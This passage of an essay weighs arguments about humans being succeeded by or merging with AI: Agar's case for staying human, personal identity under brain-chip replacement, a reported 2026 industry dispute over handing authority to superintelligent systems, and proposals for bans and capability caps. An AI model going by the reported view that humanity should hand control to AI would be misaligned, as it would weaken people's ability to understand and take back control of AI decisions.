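The first step is weaker than his argument requires, since countries without a common government still agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Even if all four steps are right, they support only a prediction, and people who expect something can still have good reason to delay it or make it less bad. The comparison with children is also weak, because parents usually choose to have children, whereas nobody has asked most people whether they want successors.

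Succession would be a much greater loss if the machines felt nothing, since nobody would be there to enjoy what they built. Experts disagree about how likely that is. In Fortune, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, says that AIs are not conscious. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, expects many researchers to consider them serious candidates for consciousness relatively soon. The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella says he would give way only to a "worthy successor" and makes consciousness one of his criteria. Nobody yet has a reliable test for it.

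Many people who expect AI to take over don't want it to. In an October lecture at Harvard, later published as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will sideline humans. He said that people in the industry agree because they think this outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who felt this way. He didn't prefer rule by a benevolent AI, but he saw no alternative once superintelligence existed, and he feared extinction more. This is one anonymous remark, so it can't show how common such resignation is.

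### Agar's case for staying human

In *Humanity's End*, Agar (2010) argued that people have strong reason to remain human. He opposed only radical enhancement, which would raise abilities far beyond what any human can now achieve. Bronstein recalls in *Book review* (2010) that Agar had earlier defended parents who wanted to enhance their children, provided this enriched the children's life plans.

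His main argument relies on species-relativism, the view that an experience can be valuable for one kind of being and not for another:

1. Many experiences matter to people because of the kind of beings they are.
2. Radical enhancement would turn people into another kind of being.
3. Those beings might not have the same experiences, or care about them.
4. People therefore have reason to refuse, judging by the values they hold now, even if the enhanced beings would be perfectly content.

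A marathon is an achievement because human legs make it hard. Someone who could run it in ten minutes without effort would have achieved very little. Marriage might suffer too, because if a wife thought a thousand times faster than her husband, his three-second remark would seem to her to last 50 minutes.

Agar also thinks that a radically longer life could remove valuable experiences, for example by giving people more to lose when they take risks. Suppose a mountain climb carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. A climber with 40 years left loses about two weeks of life on average, but one with 1,000 years left loses a year and might decide to stay at home.

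The weakest part of the argument is its reliance on species. Biologists usually assign two groups to different species if they cannot breed with each other. A woman with a computer in her brain could still have children with an unaltered man, even if she had lost all interest in marathons and marriage. A chromosome change could prevent a group of people from breeding with anyone else while leaving their minds and lives like ours. The things Agar wants to protect seem to depend on people's psychology, which can change without a change of species.

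### Is there a line to cross?

Long before he turned Agar's argument against superintelligent machines, Hughes objected that enhancement is gradual and that no boundary separates humans from posthumans.

Suppose each upgrade improves a woman's memory and reasoning by 5 percent. No single upgrade would make her a different kind of being, but after 100 of them she would be about 130 times as able as when she started. Hughes's objection therefore doesn't refute Agar, because she can end up different from how she began without crossing a clear boundary, just as a man can go bald although no single hair makes the difference.

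Agar's advice is harder to follow because he cannot tell a person which upgrade to refuse. Her values would also change a little with each upgrade, so she might never reach one that she regretted. Agar could reply that this is the danger, since she could lose everything she now cares about without noticing. But people's values have always changed in this way. A farmer from 1780 might find modern life alien and rather sad, yet few people today would want to trade places with him. People's present values also include some openness to changing them. Agar's argument therefore seems a good reason to enhance slowly and reversibly, but a weaker reason never to begin.

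Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, defends humanity by objecting to the word "superhuman" in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024). She asked the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio how a system without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could be more than human just because it solved problems faster. She thinks calling AI "superhuman" leads people to value human agency less.

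Vallor underestimated what AI could do, but her point about value doesn't depend on that estimate. A machine can prove theorems that no human could and still have no friends. Her point does little to protect people, though, because a machine without feelings could still take control. Vallor accepts that powerful AI needs much better governance, and objects only to calling it superhuman.

### Would you survive the merger?

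Even people who are happy to change their values might want to know whether they would still exist afterward. In an article that Fortune quotes, the philosopher Susan Schneider warns that they might not. Replacing the brain areas responsible for consciousness with chips might leave you behaving normally but feeling nothing. Even if the chips supported consciousness, after too many changes "the person who remains may not even be you", so you could end your own life without knowing it.

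Suppose a clinic divides Ana's brain into 100 parts and replaces one each month with a chip that does exactly the same job. Her friends notice nothing. Whether she is still alive at the end depends on what makes someone the same person over time.

According to one theory, which Derek Parfit developed in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, a person survives if enough memories, intentions and character traits connect each day's mind to the next. Under this theory, Ana survives because the chips preserve all of these. Moravec agreed that preserving the pattern preserves the person, and called the rest "mere jelly". In *Mind Children* he imagined a robot surgeon replacing a conscious patient's brain layer by layer with a computer simulation.

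According to a rival theory, a person survives only while enough of the living brain does. If that theory is right, Ana dies, perhaps about halfway through, and a machine with her memories goes home to her family. Nothing she said or did would reveal when she died.

Schneider worries mainly about enhancement, which changes the mind as well as its material. If each monthly chip also replaced 2 percent of what remained of Ana's original memories and character, she would keep 98 percent from one month to the next, but only about 13 percent after 100 months.

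| What the clinic does | If survival depends on mental continuity | If survival depends on the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces one part exactly | Ana survives | Ana survives |
| Replaces all the parts exactly, over 100 months | Ana survives | Ana dies, perhaps halfway |
| Replaces them all over 100 months and changes her by 2 percent each time | Ana survives, greatly changed | Ana dies, perhaps halfway |
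| Makes all those changes in one afternoon | Ana dies | Ana dies |

If survival depends on mental continuity, Ana would be wise to enhance slowly. She could then survive losing most of her old self over eight years, much as a woman of 70 is still the person she was at seven, though she has forgotten most of that life. But if survival depends on the brain, enhancing slowly would only delay her death.

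The brain replaces most of its molecules over the years, so a defender of the brain theory has to explain why a chip is different. One possible answer is that living tissue absorbs new molecules into a process that never stops, while a chip replaces the tissue. Copies are a problem for the continuity theory. If the clinic used its scans to build a second Ana, both would have the right connections to the original, but they couldn't both be her. No experiment could settle the matter, because both theories predict the same behavior.

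Agar treats this uncertainty as a reason to refuse the most drastic enhancements. Let p be the chance of surviving a merger, M the value of life afterward and H the value of staying human. If death is worth zero, merging is the better bet when

pM > H

If M is 1,000 good years and H is 40, any chance of survival above 4 percent would justify the gamble. But if Agar is right that people would lose much of what they value, M might be only 10 percent greater than H, and the chance would have to be above 91 percent. His case against the gamble therefore depends heavily on species-relativism. It is also weakest for people who are about to die, since they have little to lose.

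### The November 2026 dispute

People may give way to AI by letting it make more and more decisions. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Axios, November 25), Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees had reached a consensus that humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Her sources compared this to self-driving cars, arguing that once AI is clearly better at preventing deaths, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical.

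An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often advocated human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Altman had said he wanted people to have "agency over the future", and Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Neither Wang nor Altman named Anthropic.

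Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender free will to AI. He wrote that society should never sacrifice "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he opposes letting AI govern but often favors letting it do whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Suleyman agreed with Amodei. Axios told Newsweek that it stood by its report.

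The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei didn't address his earlier remarks. Most of the remarks that Mills quotes are consistent with Amodei's denial. In February Amodei said that people would want to turn "life-critical" cases over to AI, but he has also said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* comes closer to describing government by AI. It suggests, only as one possibility, an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans.

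The line between tasks and government is also less clear than Amodei suggests. AI systems that drive buses, plan routes, set fares, hire staff and write the minister's briefings are each doing a task, but together they run much of the transport department. Amodei's criticism of his rivals is fair, but Anthropic also sells AI that takes over people's work. For every company, it matters most whether people could still understand the decisions its AI makes and take back control of them.

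### Bans, rules and caps

Vinge thought laws against superhuman intelligence would fail, because anyone who gave up such an advantage would only let somebody else get it first. People have proposed limits anyway, for different reasons.

In 2002 George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi proposed a treaty against human cloning and genetic changes that children could inherit. They feared that posthumans might consider ordinary humans fit for slavery or slaughter, and that ordinary humans might strike first. Countries would have enforced the treaty through criminal law, but it would not have covered brain implants or AI. No such treaty exists, but China used its own laws to imprison He Jiankui, the scientist who created the first gene-edited babies in 2018, for three years. The children had already been born by the time he was punished.

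Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information that devices take from it. Two years later its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete brain data it had collected from a former senator's headset. In November 2025 UNESCO's member states adopted a nonbinding recommendation on neurotechnology that covers mental privacy and advises against non-medical use in children. Rules like these don't forbid merging with machines, and could make it safer.

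In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support for it. More than 100,000 people signed it. Governments could enforce a ban by tracking advanced chips, which few companies can make, and inspecting large data centers. Enforcement would become harder as better algorithms reduced the number of chips needed.

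In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limit could rise as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) points out that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

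Amodei called for a "speed limit" the same day. In *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

| Proposal | Ideal it mainly serves | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 treaty | Staying biologically human | Criminal law and inspection of fertility clinics |
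| Chile's amendment and UNESCO's recommendation | Merging safely, or refusing to | Courts in Chile, but only persuasion by UNESCO |
| 2025 call for a prohibition | Keeping humans in charge, whether or not they are augmented | Tracking chips and inspecting data centers |
| OpenAI's cap | Keeping humans in charge while they become more capable | Undecided, but outsiders would have to test unreleased models |
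| Anthropic's waiting period | None in particular, since it only buys time | The company polices itself |

OpenAI wants to measure capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had proposed it eight days earlier as a way to compare developers' models. If a model gives probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N words that actually come next, then

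perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that always gives the right word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. A lower perplexity is better.

Perplexity is useful for comparing models with each other but not for comparing them with people. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people predicted the next word worse than even a small version of GPT-3, which was clearly not superintelligent. A company can also make a model more capable without improving its predictions of text, for example by giving it more time to reason. OpenAI suggests basing the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do, which would need a separate test.

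On a podcast released on December 6, Altman said that governments would need to impose such limits so that people could still understand AI and make good predictions about the future. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is Near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that Altman didn't think the limit had to last forever, "because I think people will get smarter". Brain implants have not yet made healthy people smarter. If people's abilities include what they can do with AI, the limit would rise as AI improved.

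The rule's effect would also depend on which people it used as its standard. Suppose the rule allows AI to be up to ten times as capable as a person, and a few augmented people become five times as capable as everyone else. A limit based on the median person would stay at ten times ordinary ability, but one based on the most capable people would rise to 50 times. A small group could then loosen the limit for the whole world by augmenting itself.
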